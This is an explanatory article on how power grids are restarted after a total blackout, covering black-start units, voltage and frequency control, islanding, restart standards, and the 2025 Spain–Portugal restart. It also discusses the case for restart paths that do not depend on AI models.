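# Restarting a power grid without central control: black start, islanding, microgrids and independence from AI

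## Why can a dead grid not simply be switched back on?

A total blackout leaves the whole grid without voltage, from the power stations and high-voltage lines to the substations and local cables. Most power stations cannot start without electricity from somewhere else. Engineers must use the few that can to rebuild the network piece by piece, keeping the power going in equal to the power customers take out at every moment. They call restarting a grid, or part of one, without outside supply a black start. After a large blackout, this can take anything from hours to days.

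*Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor et al., 2019) traces black start planning to the blackout of 9 November 1965. Automatic controls cut a line between New York State and Ontario, and within 20 minutes a cascade of protective disconnections had left 30 million customers without power, some for up to 13 hours. Many utilities then found they lacked the electricity to shut down their stations safely, let alone restart them. The federal inquiry concluded that the industry had given "little thought" to this possibility, and utilities have planned for it since.

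### Frequency: the balance of supply and demand

Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, completing 50 cycles in Europe and 60 in North America. That rate is the frequency, in hertz (Hz). It comes from rotation: the generators in conventional power stations all spin in step, so that an interconnected grid behaves like one large machine, as NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) puts it. (NERC is the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid.)

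The wires themselves store almost no energy. If customers take more than the power stations feed in, the difference comes out of the spinning masses of the generators, which slow down, and frequency falls. If the stations feed in too much, the machines speed up. A textbook relation gives the rate at which frequency changes in the first instant, before anything corrects it:

rate of change = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

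Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the gap between supply and demand, and S is the combined capacity of the running generators. H is their inertia, measured as the number of seconds the energy in their spinning masses could supply full output.

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why this matters after a blackout. Take a 50 Hz grid with 50,000 MW of generators running and an inertia of four seconds. Connecting a town that draws 10 MW lowers the frequency by about a thousandth of a hertz per second, which nobody would notice. If the same town is connected to a single 100 MW generator with the same inertia of four seconds, the frequency falls by more than 0.6 Hz per second. Without correction, it would reach 47.5 Hz after four seconds, and large generators commonly disconnect around that frequency to prevent damage. Solar panels and batteries complicate this because they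 feed the grid through power electronics and have no spinning mass locked to it. Their electronics can imitate inertia, though NERC notes that they do so with varying success.

A grid with only a few generators running can reconnect customers only in small groups. Each group draws more power than it normally would, because heaters, refrigerators and motors that have been off for hours all start together. Gracia and colleagues warn that a mismatch between supply and demand at this stage can black out the restored section again and force operators to start over.

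### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through equipment. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place, and operators have to keep it within a range at each substation. Motors stall if voltage drops too low, while excessive voltage damages insulation and causes protective devices to disconnect generators and lines.

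Voltage on a high-voltage grid depends mostly on reactive power. FERC's *Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption* (2005), a staff paper from the US federal energy regulator, distinguishes it from real power, which most engineers outside the United States call active power. Active power, measured in watts, turns motors and lights lamps. Reactive power, measured in var, does no such work. It comes from energy flowing back and forth between the grid and the magnetic fields that motors and transformers need, which build up and collapse with every cycle. Reactive power still uses line capacity. A line carrying 80 MW of active power and 60 Mvar of reactive power is as heavily loaded as one carrying 100 MW of active power alone, because the two add like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle.

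Equipment lowers voltage by absorbing reactive power and raises it by producing reactive power. Generators can do either. Active power can travel long distances, but advisers to the U.S. Department of Energy have pointed out that reactive power has to come from nearby. Spare generating capacity in another region therefore can't help a town whose voltage is failing.

A long line with few customers on it produces reactive power, which raises its voltage. This complicates a restart, when every line starts out empty, and it can also bring down a healthy grid. The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by excess voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. At 12:32:57 generators producing 355 MW disconnected around Granada. They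 had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and a second after that 928 MW across five provinces. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Automatic devices had cut off customers as designed, but that corrects a shortage of power and does not reduce excess voltage.

### Power stations that need power

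A coal-fired power station has to pump water, blow air into the furnace, crush and convey coal, and run its controls before it can make any electricity. The equipment that does this is called the auxiliary load, and its larger motors range from a few hundred to several thousand horsepower, according to WECC, the reliability body for western North America. Most conventional generators also need an outside current to create the magnetic field they use to turn motion into electricity. A stopped station draws all this power from the grid when the grid is live, but after a blackout the grid has none to supply.

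How much it needs depends on the type of plant. The percentages below come from Gracia and colleagues, who took them from a 2015 conference paper about a hydroelectric station, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. The middle column scales them to a 500 MW station.

| Type of station | Start-up power, share of capacity | For a 500 MW station | Usual time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7–8% | 35–40 MW | Several days |
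| Coal and other steam plant | 7–8% | 35–40 MW | Many hours |
| Gas turbine | 1.5–2% | 7.5–10 MW | Under an hour |
| Hydroelectric | 0.5–1% | 2.5–5 MW | Under an hour |

A small diesel generator can supply enough power to start a hydroelectric turbine, which runs on water already stored behind the dam. A large coal station would need a source closer in size to a small power station. Hydroelectric turbines made up about 40% of the units that American utilities maintained and tested for black start in 2019, but only about 10% of the country's generating capacity.

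Gas turbines need little power to start, but they depend on pressure in the pipeline, and the compressors that maintain it often run on electricity. Nuclear stations need outside power for their safety systems after a shutdown, and American rules keep the reactors from restarting while the grid is still unstable. In the early hours, a station can therefore be more useful for starting its neighbours than for supplying homes.

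### Who controls a running grid, and how fast

The lowest layer of grid control consists of automatic devices at the power stations. A governor measures local frequency and opens or closes the valve that feeds the turbine, much as cruise control works a car's throttle. Governors act within milliseconds to seconds. Most follow a rule called droop, under which a machine adds more power the further frequency falls. At the 5% setting that NERC gives as typical, a fall of 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid brings the generator to full output, and smaller falls add a proportionate share of it. A 500 MW machine therefore adds about 17 MW for a drop of 0.1 Hz, ignoring a small dead band in which the governor does not react. Because every governor measures the same grid frequency, the machines share the load without communicating. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to normal.

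The next layer is the substations, which hold transformers, circuit breakers, and protective relays that open a breaker within a fraction of a second when current, voltage or frequency leaves a set range. A small on-site computer, the remote terminal unit, sends measurements to the control centre and carries out the centre's commands. People can also do this work by reading the gauges and operating the breakers from a local panel, but they have to drive there first.

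Control centres oversee the substations. The transmission operator runs the high-voltage grid from one centre, and distribution operators run the local networks from their own. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements, typically every two to six seconds, and lets an operator open or close a breaker hundreds of kilometres away. The energy management system (EMS) is the software that interprets these measurements. Its main tools, listed in a glossary that FERC staff compiled with NERC, include a state estimator, which calculates the present condition of the grid, and a tool that tests what would happen if a given line or generator failed.

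A third tool, automatic generation control, signals power stations to raise or lower output until frequency returns to normal. It first compares the flows across an area's borders with the schedule, and frequency with its normal value. In NERC's worked example, an area that has agreed to import 300 MW is importing 310 MW while frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 Hz. After allowing for the area's duty to help correct frequency, the area is 5 MW short. These signals start later than the devices described below. According to ERCOT's *An Introduction to BES Frequency Management after a Generator Trips Off-line* (2014), a training text from the Texas grid operator, they normally begin about 30 seconds after the loss of a generator, and no central command is necessary before then.

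The market is the slowest layer. Buyers and sellers settle in advance which stations will run, and operators call on reserves or reschedule generation over periods from about ten minutes to hours. European practice has long followed the same order. Under UCTE's *Policy 1* (2009), the rulebook of ENTSO-E's predecessor, every party contributes to the first response within seconds, but only transmission operators make the correction over the following minutes.

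In the Iberian blackout, voltage rose faster than staff could respond. Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but staff had to connect them manually, which took time. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in service, and the rest came too late. The ENTSO-E panel's recommendations include better automatic voltage control by the generators, which would act quickly and on site. The panel considers the solutions technically feasible already.

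### Central control, fixed automation and AI coordination

Much of this machinery is automatic and some is centrally controlled, but neither makes it artificial intelligence. Central control means that people or software in one place decide what distant equipment does, as when an operator closes a faraway breaker through SCADA. Fixed automation follows rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. For example, anyone with the settings of a governor with 5% droop can work out beforehand what it will do at 59.9 Hz. AI coordination means that models trained on data choose or recommend generator output, switching or restart order, or handle the data and commands on which operators rely. For example, a model trained on years of control-centre records could use live measurements to recommend which line to disconnect.

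These categories overlap. Automatic generation control is central, but it is fixed automation because its formula can be read. Learned models can run outside a control centre. For example, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency issued with eight partner agencies, mentions industrial controllers that run small trained models for tasks such as local load balancing. A utility could therefore lose its control centre and still have AI in its substations, or remove every learned model and keep its control centre.

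Whether a grid can restart without AI depends on what counts as AI. CISA's definition also includes much conventional industrial logic that does not learn, and hardly any modern power station could start without that logic. The question is useful only if "AI" means learned models. Their behaviour is hard to work out from their settings, and CISA warns that they can become less accurate on data unlike their training data. This is a particular concern in a blackout, when conditions are far from normal operation.

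CISA also warns that staff who lean on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. If AI systems come to run grids and then fail, become unavailable or give answers that nobody can trust, people would have to restore power without them. The last case is probably the hardest, because plausible but wrong advice is harder to notice than a model that has stopped, especially during a blackout, when many of the measurements operators would check it against are also missing. Operators would need an AI-independent restart path, which is a route from the first self-starting generator to the supplied customer on which no step requires a learned model. The grid already has the governors, relays and local panels that such a path would use, and eight organisations with restart duties told FERC and NERC staff that their first generators can start without SCADA or an EMS.

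## How do operators restart a grid after a total blackout?

Operators restart a dead grid from a generator that can start without outside power. They use it to start larger power stations and reconnect customers as output grows. They usually do this in several places at once, then join the restored sections. Beginning in 2014, staff from FERC and NERC reviewed the restart plans of nine North American organisations, and their findings describe in detail how utilities prepare. The *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27* describes the British approach. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public corporation that runs Great Britain's electricity system, published it as a draft for comment until February 2026.

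### Finding out what still works

Operators first establish how far the blackout reaches. They check which lines and substations have failed, which generators could start soon, and whether any part of the grid has survived as a power island, which can supply start-up power at once. All nine organisations relied mainly on SCADA for this. A large blackout sets off many alarms, and after earlier events some of the organisations had added filters to sort them. One regional coordinator has its transmission operators report on a standard form, which they practise using in drills.

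Operators have limited time to restart the grid because substation equipment runs on batteries during a blackout. They typically size these batteries to last eight hours, though some install 24-hour batteries at priority or remote sites. When a battery runs down, operators can no longer monitor that substation or control its breakers from the control centre.

Operators next open breakers. A blackout leaves many of them closed, so whole districts stay wired together, and the first small generator would otherwise have to supply all of them at once. Staff open either every breaker in the dead area or only those around the route they intend to use. Opening every breaker gives a clean starting point but takes longer, and a breaker that has lost its supply has only enough stored energy for a few operations. Distribution operators also divide their networks into blocks of customers that they can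 reconnect one at a time.

### Starting the first generator

A black-start unit has its own source for its auxiliary load, usually a diesel generator or a battery. Staff start the pumps and fans, bring the unit up to speed, and close its breaker onto a dead busbar, the set of conductors in a substation to which lines and transformers connect. The unit then sets voltage and frequency on its own. In the plans that FERC staff reviewed, black-start units ranged from about 25 MVA to groups of more than 1,000 MVA, and took between five minutes and several hours to start. (MVA, or megavolt-amperes, measures capacity for active and reactive power together.)

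The types of source differ in speed, size and, most importantly, in what can stop them. The times and sizes in this table are rough engineering values for equipment in good working order.

| Source | Time to first power | Typical size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric station | Minutes | A few MW to several hundred | Low water; limits on river flow |
| Pumped storage | Minutes | 100 MW to over 1,000 MW | Upper reservoir may be too empty |
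| Gas turbine with diesel starter | About 10 minutes to an hour | 25 to 300 MW | Gas supply may fail in the same blackout |
| Battery with grid-forming inverters | Seconds to minutes | Tens to hundreds of MW | Runs down within hours; little current beyond its rating |
| Direct-current interconnector | Minutes, if the far end is live | Hundreds of MW to over 1,000 MW | Depends on a neighbour that still has power |

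Operators can partly manage the risk of water shortages. One organisation keeps a minimum amount of water in its pumped-storage reservoir for a restart, and others expect regulators to waive river-flow limits in an emergency.

Gas is harder to plan around, because the power stations that would supply the pipeline compressors may be waiting for gas. According to a federal study of black-start units in Texas, quoted in the trade publication Utility Dive, the gas supply chain might be "severely stressed or completely unavailable" during a restart. Several utilities therefore list gas compressors among the first customers to reconnect. Most of the nine organisations also had black-start units that could burn oil as well as gas, and some kept enough fuel on site for 48 to 72 hours. But a restart may take longer than that, and the lorries that deliver more oil need fuel and working communications.

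A battery can help restart a grid only if it has a grid-forming inverter, which turns the battery's direct current into alternating current and sets the voltage and frequency itself. Most solar farms and many batteries use grid-following inverters, which need a live network to copy. In June 2023, engineers used a battery with grid-forming inverters to restart part of an isolated British network.

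Interconnectors have become more useful for restarting a grid in the last decade. None of the nine American plans used direct-current lines in the early stages, because most existing lines had an older type of converter that needs a working grid at both ends. Newer voltage-source converters can feed a dead network. NESO's *Closedown Report* (2023), on a project to restart from local generators, lists interconnectors and large power stations as restart providers in Britain's current strategy. Power from a neighbouring grid is not black start in the strict sense, but planners count it as a source because the receiving network also starts without power.

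Some stations have a "trip to house load" capability, which lets them disconnect from the grid when it fails and keep running to power their own equipment. Operators can then use them to start other stations without waiting for them to warm up. In the United States, these were mostly large coal units, and some owners had begun to retire them by the time of the FERC review.

### Energising the cranking path

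Operators then send power from the first unit to the next power station by closing breakers one by one along the cranking path, checking the voltage after each step. Most of the nine organisations had also identified and simulated a second path, in case a storm or fault had damaged the first.

Voltage is the main difficulty on an empty path. A line acts as a long capacitor, with the conductors as one plate and the ground as the other, and it produces reactive power whenever it is live:

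Q = V² × B × length

V is the voltage between conductors. B is the susceptance, which measures how strongly each kilometre of line behaves as a capacitor. It is typically about 4 microsiemens per kilometre for a 400 kV overhead line at 50 Hz, so 100 km of line produces 400,000² × 0.000004 × 100, or 64 Mvar. A 132 kV line has a susceptance of about 2.8 microsiemens per kilometre, so the same length produces only about 5 Mvar.

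The generator has to absorb this reactive power by weakening its own magnetic field. If the field becomes too weak, the machine falls out of step. A 100 MVA generator can typically absorb around a third of its rating (about 33 Mvar), so it can manage the 132 kV line easily but not the 400 kV line without help. Underground cables are worse because they can draw many times the charging current of an overhead line at the same voltage.

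Operators can keep voltage from rising too high by connecting shunt reactors, running the generator at a lower voltage, or connecting some customers before extending the path. The current those customers draw makes lines and transformers absorb reactive power. Some of the nine organisations set a minimum customer load per mile before staff may energise their highest-voltage lines.

The voltage problem also affects the choice of restart strategy. In the core-island approach, as American planners call it, operators start a generating unit, supply a nearby power station over a short path, and add customers and generators around it step by step. This gives a more stable island early, but distant substations wait longer for power and their batteries may run out. The backbone approach begins with a larger unit and a long high-voltage route across the region. Power reaches more stations and substations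 sooner, but the risk of excess voltage is greater. Many planners combine the two, and the better choice probably depends on whether a region has large black-start units and enough reactors along the route.

Transformers cause a different kind of disturbance. A transformer's iron core carries a magnetic field and stays partly magnetised after the blackout. If an operator connects the transformer at the wrong moment in the voltage cycle, the new field adds to the old one and the core saturates, meaning it cannot carry any more. The transformer then draws a surge of current, called inrush, that can reach several times its normal full-load current and take seconds to die away. This causes only a flicker on a strong grid, but with a single small generator the voltage may drop sharply. The distorted current can also set off resonance in long empty lines, which pushes voltage up. Engineers can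 avoid these problems with soft energisation, connecting the line and transformer first and then raising the generator's voltage gradually from zero.

Protective relays can also respond wrongly during a restart, because engineers choose their settings for a strong grid. For example, if the only source on a 400 kV line is a 100 MVA generator whose internal and transformer reactance totals 30%, a short circuit near the generator would draw about 480 amperes. The same line might carry 2,000 amperes on an ordinary day, so a relay set to trip well above normal current would not detect the fault. Relays may also mistake harmless inrush current for a fault and disconnect the path. Planners check these settings beforehand and may switch to a more sensitive set for a restart, although this causes more false trips. Batteries make faults harder to detect, because most inverters can supply only slightly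 more than their rated current.

### Starting the next power station

When the path reaches the next station, the black-start unit has to start that station's largest motors. FERC staff mention motors of 10,000 horsepower, or about 7.5 MW. Connected directly, such a motor might draw 40 to 50 MVA for several seconds while it speeds up. That is nearly half the capacity of a 100 MVA generator, and the voltage may dip so far that the motor stalls. Variable-speed drives bring the motor up to speed gradually, which makes a successful start much more likely.

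Operators choose the second station partly by how quickly it can restart. Some of the nine organisations gave priority to stations that can start within about four hours. Some steam stations' boilers restart quickly while hot but need many more hours once they have cooled, so NESO asks British generators how long they would take to reconnect if outside power returned after 12, 24, 36 or 72 hours.

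Planners have to divide a small amount of early power between starting generators and preventing damage. Every plan that covers a nuclear station puts it first, so that its safety systems have power. Other early customers include oil pumps and the pumps that keep insulating oil under pressure in some underground cables. If a cable loses that pressure, it can fail when operators energise it, leaving part of the route unusable for the rest of the restart. The organisations differed on how to divide the power, and some supplied priority customers before they started larger units.

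### Adding customers in blocks

Generators need customers to supply during a restart because many large units cannot run steadily below a certain output, and an island's voltage can rise too high without demand. Adding too much demand at once stops the generator, so operators reconnect customers in blocks.

Suppose an operator connects a 5 MW block of load to a 100 MVA unit on a 50 Hz network. The unit has an inertia of three seconds, which is towards the lower end of the usual range. Frequency initially falls at 50 × 5 / (2 × 3 × 100), or about 0.42 Hz per second. If the turbine steadily raises its output to match the load over three seconds, the total fall is half of 0.42 × 3, or about 0.63 Hz, and frequency reaches a minimum near 49.4 Hz.

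If the block instead draws 10 MW because the customers have been without power for hours, the frequency initially falls twice as fast, at about 0.83 Hz per second, and its lowest point is about 48.75 Hz. In continental Europe, relays begin cutting off customers automatically at 49 Hz. This would help a large grid that is short of power, but in a small island it may cut off so many customers that the generator has surplus power, speeds up and disconnects itself. Planners mostly avoid areas with these relays during the first steps, and some then begin with the areas whose relays act at the lowest frequency.

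Engineers call the extra demand when power returns after a long outage cold load pickup. Electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they all come on together and stay on until the houses warm up, which may take an hour or more. Some organisations calculate the size of load blocks separately for each season.

The plans that FERC staff reviewed limit the size of each block in different ways:

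- 5% of running capacity, whatever the plant
- 5% for steam units, 15% for hydroelectric units and 25% for gas turbines
- 5% of running capacity or a fixed ceiling of 25 MW or 100 MW, whichever is smaller

The differences by plant type reflect how quickly each turbine can raise its output, but the highest figure looks high for a single machine. On the 100 MVA unit above, a 25 MW block would lower frequency by about 2 Hz per second, so frequency would reach 49 Hz in half a second. Only a very fast turbine, or one with more inertia, could stop that drop. Operators also keep spare capacity. One plan keeps half of the running capacity free, and another keeps about eight times the size of the next large block in reserve.

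Governors with droop control leave a small frequency error after each load step. With the usual 5% setting, adding a 5 MW block to a 100 MW machine would leave frequency about 0.125 Hz low. In a newly restarted island, operators therefore often put one generator into isochronous mode, in which the governor keeps correcting until frequency is back to normal. The other generators share load by droop. Operators normally choose only one isochronous generator because two would work against each other.

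NESO calls post-blackout demand "under-researched" and suggests that much of the forecast demand may never appear, because factories stay closed and people behave differently. Rooftop solar inverters also wait before they reconnect, so a street may draw its full demand from the grid at first and much less a few minutes later. NESO planned a research project for early 2026 to estimate post-blackout demand in each region.

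NESO's model of a British restart assumes that the first block reaches customers two and a half hours after NESO declares the emergency, and that further blocks follow every ten minutes on average. It also assumes that each attempt to connect a block has a 5% chance of failure, which falls as the generator takes on more load. If the chance stayed at 5%, an island would connect its first ten blocks without a failure only about 60% of the time. If it were 1% throughout, the figure would be about 90%.

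According to the model, moving to ten-minute blocks everywhere would shorten the time to restore 60% of demand by about a third. Cutting failures from 5% to 1% would shorten it by about a quarter. NESO gives both figures relative to existing capability, so they cannot simply be added. Faster switching could also reduce reliability, because operators would have less time to see how the last block had settled.

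### Joining the islands and restoring the rest

Most operators build several islands at once, so that a collapse in one leaves the others running. NESO assumes that engineers can start 12 local plans simultaneously, ten in England and Wales and two in Scotland. Operators eventually have to synchronise the islands.

Two islands that have grown separately run at slightly different frequencies, so their voltage waves drift past each other. If an operator closes the connecting breaker when the waves are far apart, a surge of current flows between the islands and can damage generators or shut down both islands. The organisations in the FERC review wanted each island's voltage between 90% and 110% of normal, and one required the two voltages to be within 2% of each other. On their 60 Hz grid, they wanted frequency between 59.75 and 61 Hz. They allowed a phase difference of at most 20 or 30 degrees,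 where 360 degrees is a full cycle.

Even a small difference in frequency leaves operators little time to connect two islands. If one island runs 0.1 Hz faster than the other, the phase difference goes through a full circle every ten seconds and stays within 20 degrees of zero for only about 1.1 seconds. Operators usually adjust one island until the drift is slow, and a synchronism-check relay stops the breaker from closing at the wrong moment.

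They also check that the combined island could survive the loss of its largest generator. The software that normally makes this check receives too few measurements to work at this stage, so engineers run separate studies instead. Many plans place the joining point at a power station, where staff routinely synchronise generators and can adjust speed and voltage on the spot. One organisation preferred the highest-voltage line available, which can carry more power between the islands.

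Bigger islands can take bigger blocks of load, and each new generator brings inertia and spare output. NERC requires restart plans to bring the grid to the point where the need to control frequency or voltage no longer determines which customers operators reconnect next. After that, operators can reconnect customers by need, return control to the usual balancing systems, and restore the remaining lines and customers. This handover also needs planning, and FERC staff found that some plans contained little on what should trigger it or on the steps and checks it requires.

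### Help from a live neighbour

Operators can extend a live grid into the dead one after a partial blackout, or when a neighboring country still has power. Engineers call this top-down restoration, while restarting from local black-start units is bottom-up.

Restarting is much easier when a neighbouring grid is still live. The neighbour's generators hold the frequency, so the size of each block of load matters far less. The restored area is already in step with the neighbour, so operators don't need to synchronise it. Protective relays also work better, because a strong grid can deliver plenty of current into a fault.

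Long, empty lines still produce excess voltage. The connection to the neighbouring grid also limits how much power can flow, and towns far from the border have to wait. Operators therefore often restart from the border and from power stations inside the country at the same time. Spain did this in April 2025, using power from France and Morocco alongside its own hydroelectric stations.

Relying only on a neighbour would be risky, since the disturbance that blacked out one grid may have reached the other. All nine organisations in the FERC review designed their plans to work without connections to neighbours, except to black-start units they had contracted in advance across a boundary. Their plans deliberately don't specify which neighbour to reconnect to first. Great Britain has less choice because only direct-current links join it to other countries. It receives power through these links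 but does not share a frequency with the grids at the other end.

### Who has to plan and test

In North America, transmission operators are mainly responsible for restarting the grid. NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005-3) requires each of them to have a plan approved by a regional reliability coordinator. The plan must name the black-start units, the cranking paths, the first switching steps and the acceptable limits for voltage and frequency. Operators must keep copies in both their main and backup control rooms. NERC's companion standard, *System Restoration Coordination*, requires reliability coordinators to write a plan for their wider area.

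| Duty under EOP-005-3 | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Review the plan | Every year |
| Train control-centre operators in restoration | Every year |
| Test each black-start unit | Every three years |
| Show that the plan would work, by simulation, testing or study of real events | Every five years |
| Train field staff who have unusual restart tasks | Two hours every two years |
| Train the staff who start black-start units | Two hours every two years |

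The three-year test requires a unit to start without support from the grid and energise a busbar. If energising a busbar is not possible during the test, the tester need only confirm that the unit could do it. The test does not require the unit to energise the cranking path and start the next station's motors. Some organisations in the FERC review did test this, by isolating the route, energising it and starting the second station, but elsewhere the same test would have cut off customers. For that reason, and because tougher tests might discourage owners from offering black-start units, the reviewers did not propose a stricter rule. They recommended a further study, which found that operators had enough black-start units and advised wider voluntary testing, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*.

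The reviewers also found that operators had to update their plans after a permanent change to the grid, but not when damage put a line or generator out of action for a long time. Their 2016 report recommended closing this gap. The revised standard still refers only to permanent changes, so an operator could comply without updating its plan even if a key part of its cranking path was out of service for months.

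Cold weather has since become the main concern. *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections recommendations* (Peters, 2025) traces the latest joint study to Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. *Worksheet for RRS Response to Black Start Study Recommendations* (NYSRC, 2026), in which New York's reliability council asks its members how they measure up, lists the study's recommendations. Owners should consider testing dual-fuel units on their backup fuel, timing the switch between fuels, and running these tests in severe cold where practical. Utilities and gas companies should work out together which pipelines and compressors a restart depends on. The study also raises the question of whether waivers of pollution limits could be obtained during a blackout, when the unit and its regulator might be in another state. The recommendations are voluntary.

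In the European Union, a 2017 regulation called the Network Code on Emergency and Restoration requires every transmission operator to prepare a restoration plan, and generators that provide black start to test that ability at least every three years. Britain adopted these rules before it left the EU and keeps a restoration plan under them, which was revised in March 2024 to take account of a newer national standard (NESO, 2025).

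That national standard, the Electricity System Restoration Standard, goes further by setting deadlines for restoring customers. NESO must be able to restore 60% of peak demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours, and all of Great Britain's peak demand within five days. According to NESO's *GC0156*, a page on changes to the industry's technical rules, the UK government put the standard into the system operator's licence in October 2021. The operator has until 31 December 2026 to comply.

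With less than three months to go, NESO expects to comply. In its 2025 count, it had agreements with generators totalling 72 GW. Those with 60 GW had confirmed that they would be able to withstand 72 hours without outside power by the deadline, but only those with 56 GW had confirmed that they would complete all the required checks, including telephone and cyber-security tests. NESO considers that enough to meet the targets. However, the figures reflect generators' commitments rather than results, and NESO plans selective site inspections only in later years.

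Practical tests have covered part of the process. NESO reported 13 completed assessments of contracted providers, with four more scheduled. One completed assessment began with the first unit, moved through several voltage levels, restored supplies and synchronised a second generator. The others NESO describes were narrower, such as energising a single large transformer.

A rule change is also running late. NESO planned to add the ten-minute interval between blocks and the seven regional plans to the Grid Code, the technical rulebook, before the deadline. A working group on GC0186, a proposed change on regional plans, now expects to send its final report to Ofgem, the energy regulator, in late spring 2027. NESO says making the change by the deadline would be ideal but "not critical". Distribution operators have said they can meet the ten-minute interval without a formal rule, but NESO has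 to rely on their assurance until the rule changes.

The standard requires a capability that nobody can measure directly without a national blackout. NESO estimates it with a probabilistic model, and an industry group that no longer meets chose many of the model's assumptions. In its risk register, NESO gives its highest combined score, four out of five for both likelihood and impact, to the possibility that those assumptions no longer match reality.

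## How did recent restarts of national grids go?

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Portugal restored its whole transmission grid in about 12 hours and Spain in about 16, although some Spanish customers waited longer for power. Both countries published unusually detailed records of the restart, so outsiders can compare the plans with what happened. Chile and Cuba have also restarted their national grids recently, with much less help from neighbouring countries.

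The Iberian collapse, in which generators disconnected one after another because of excess voltage, had several causes. ENTSO-E's expert panel found that Spain's wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they could not respond when voltage rose, and that some conventional generators did not follow the rules on reactive power. Spain also let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves. In the half hour before the collapse, Spanish and French operators damped two episodes of power swings, but their measures also raised voltage. A Spanish government committee that included military and intelligence cyber specialists found no evidence of a cyberattack, according to the public version of its findings, La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis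 28A*.

### Spain: islands that grew from the borders

Spain's restart plans covered seven zones and relied on hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power, but the first supply came from France. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, received voltage at its Hernani substation in the Basque Country at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. The first customers, with a demand of 31 MW, got power back at 13:07 through a transformer at Irún, on the French border.

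Morocco began supplying voltage to southern Spain at 13:04, at first with only 100 MW of support. The link then tripped unexpectedly, and operators had to restart the southern island from nothing at about 14:34. A second French connection, to Vic in Catalonia, came back at 13:35.

Several Spanish hydroelectric stations had meanwhile begun their own black starts. Iberdrola España says its Aldeadávila station on the Duero and Ricobayo station on the Esla helped make Salamanca and Zamora two of the first provinces to recover. By 15:30 Spain had eight islands running, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the expert panel's factual report of October 2025.

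Operators gave priority to the nuclear stations, as restart plans usually do. Four reactors that had been producing nearly 3.4 GW in total had shut down safely, and emergency generators were running their cooling systems. By 14:46 every nuclear station had confirmed a secure outside supply. The nuclear stations did not help to restore the grid, so operators relied on hydroelectric and gas-fired stations. *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025), an early analysis from a German university, found that gas generation rose from about 5 GW before the blackout to about 12 GW during the restart.

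The first thermal unit connected at 15:14, more than two and a half hours after the collapse. Operators then joined the islands during the afternoon and evening:

- 17:49: the Duero island and the Basque Country
- 18:43: Asturias and Cantabria with the Basque Country
- 19:32: the Duero and the south
- 19:40: the centre and the south
- 19:53: Catalonia and the Basque Country

The 19:32 connection was probably the most delicate. Morocco's grid is normally synchronized with Europe's through Spain, but the collapse had separated them. The southern island was therefore following Moroccan frequency while the Duero island followed French frequency, and operators had to match the two before closing the breaker.

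France eventually sent up to 2 GW and Morocco 900 MW. Together that was about 12% of the 25 GW Spain had been using, so the neighbours could not have supplied the country themselves. They helped mainly by providing stable voltage and frequency early on, which let Spanish power stations start without having to keep an isolated part of the grid stable on their own.

Spain's recovery was slow at first and then sped up. At 19:37, seven hours after the collapse, the country had recovered about a fifth of demand, some 5.5 GW, according to operator figures that the trade publication Enlit reported that evening. By about 23:00, three and a half hours later, it had recovered 12.8 GW, roughly half. The number of connected thermal units rose from 13 at 21:20 to 21 at 23:32 and 31 at 03:09, and each one allowed operators to reconnect customers in bigger blocks.

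Automatic generation control came back late. Spain's restarted at 00:06 with one participant, and three more joined over the next 70 minutes. Until then the islands had depended on governors, instructions to individual stations, and the frequency of the French and Moroccan grids.

How long the restart took depends on which milestone counts as the end. Red Eléctrica (2025) reported that all of Spain's transmission substations were live by 04:00, which gives the usual figure of 16 hours. By 07:00, after eighteen and a half hours, 99.95% of demand was back. Red Eléctrica did not declare supply fully restored and end the state of emergency until 14:36, 26 hours after the collapse. The committee's chronology lists all of Madrid as supplied by 00:30, but one distribution company reported that it finished restoring supply to its Madrid customers only at 12:15. The electricity market resumed last,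 with schedules for 30 April.

### Portugal: two stations that would not start

Portugal shares a land border only with Spain, which had also lost power, so it could not restart using a neighbour's electricity. REN, its transmission operator, had two stations that could start without outside power: Tapada do Outeiro, a 990 MW gas-fired plant kept purely as a reserve, and Castelo de Bode, a 159 MW hydroelectric plant. REN requested the two black starts at 12:35 and 12:43, within ten minutes of the blackout, according to PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout*.

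Both stations failed at first, then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, according to ENTSO-E's first chronology (2025). REN could then begin two islands, one in the north and one in the south. By 16:11, Portugal's grid had been without a working power source of its own for more than three and a half hours. Even at full output, the two plants could have covered only about a fifth of the 5,900 MW that Portugal lost, and the much smaller of the two could not have started large stations quickly.

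Portugal received help through Spain once Spain had rebuilt enough of its own network. After the Duero island joined the Basque Country at 17:49, voltage from France could reach the substation at Aldeadávila, near the Portuguese border. Red Eléctrica energised the first line from there into Portugal at 18:36, six hours after the blackout began. Portuguese operators could then work with the European grid's frequency.

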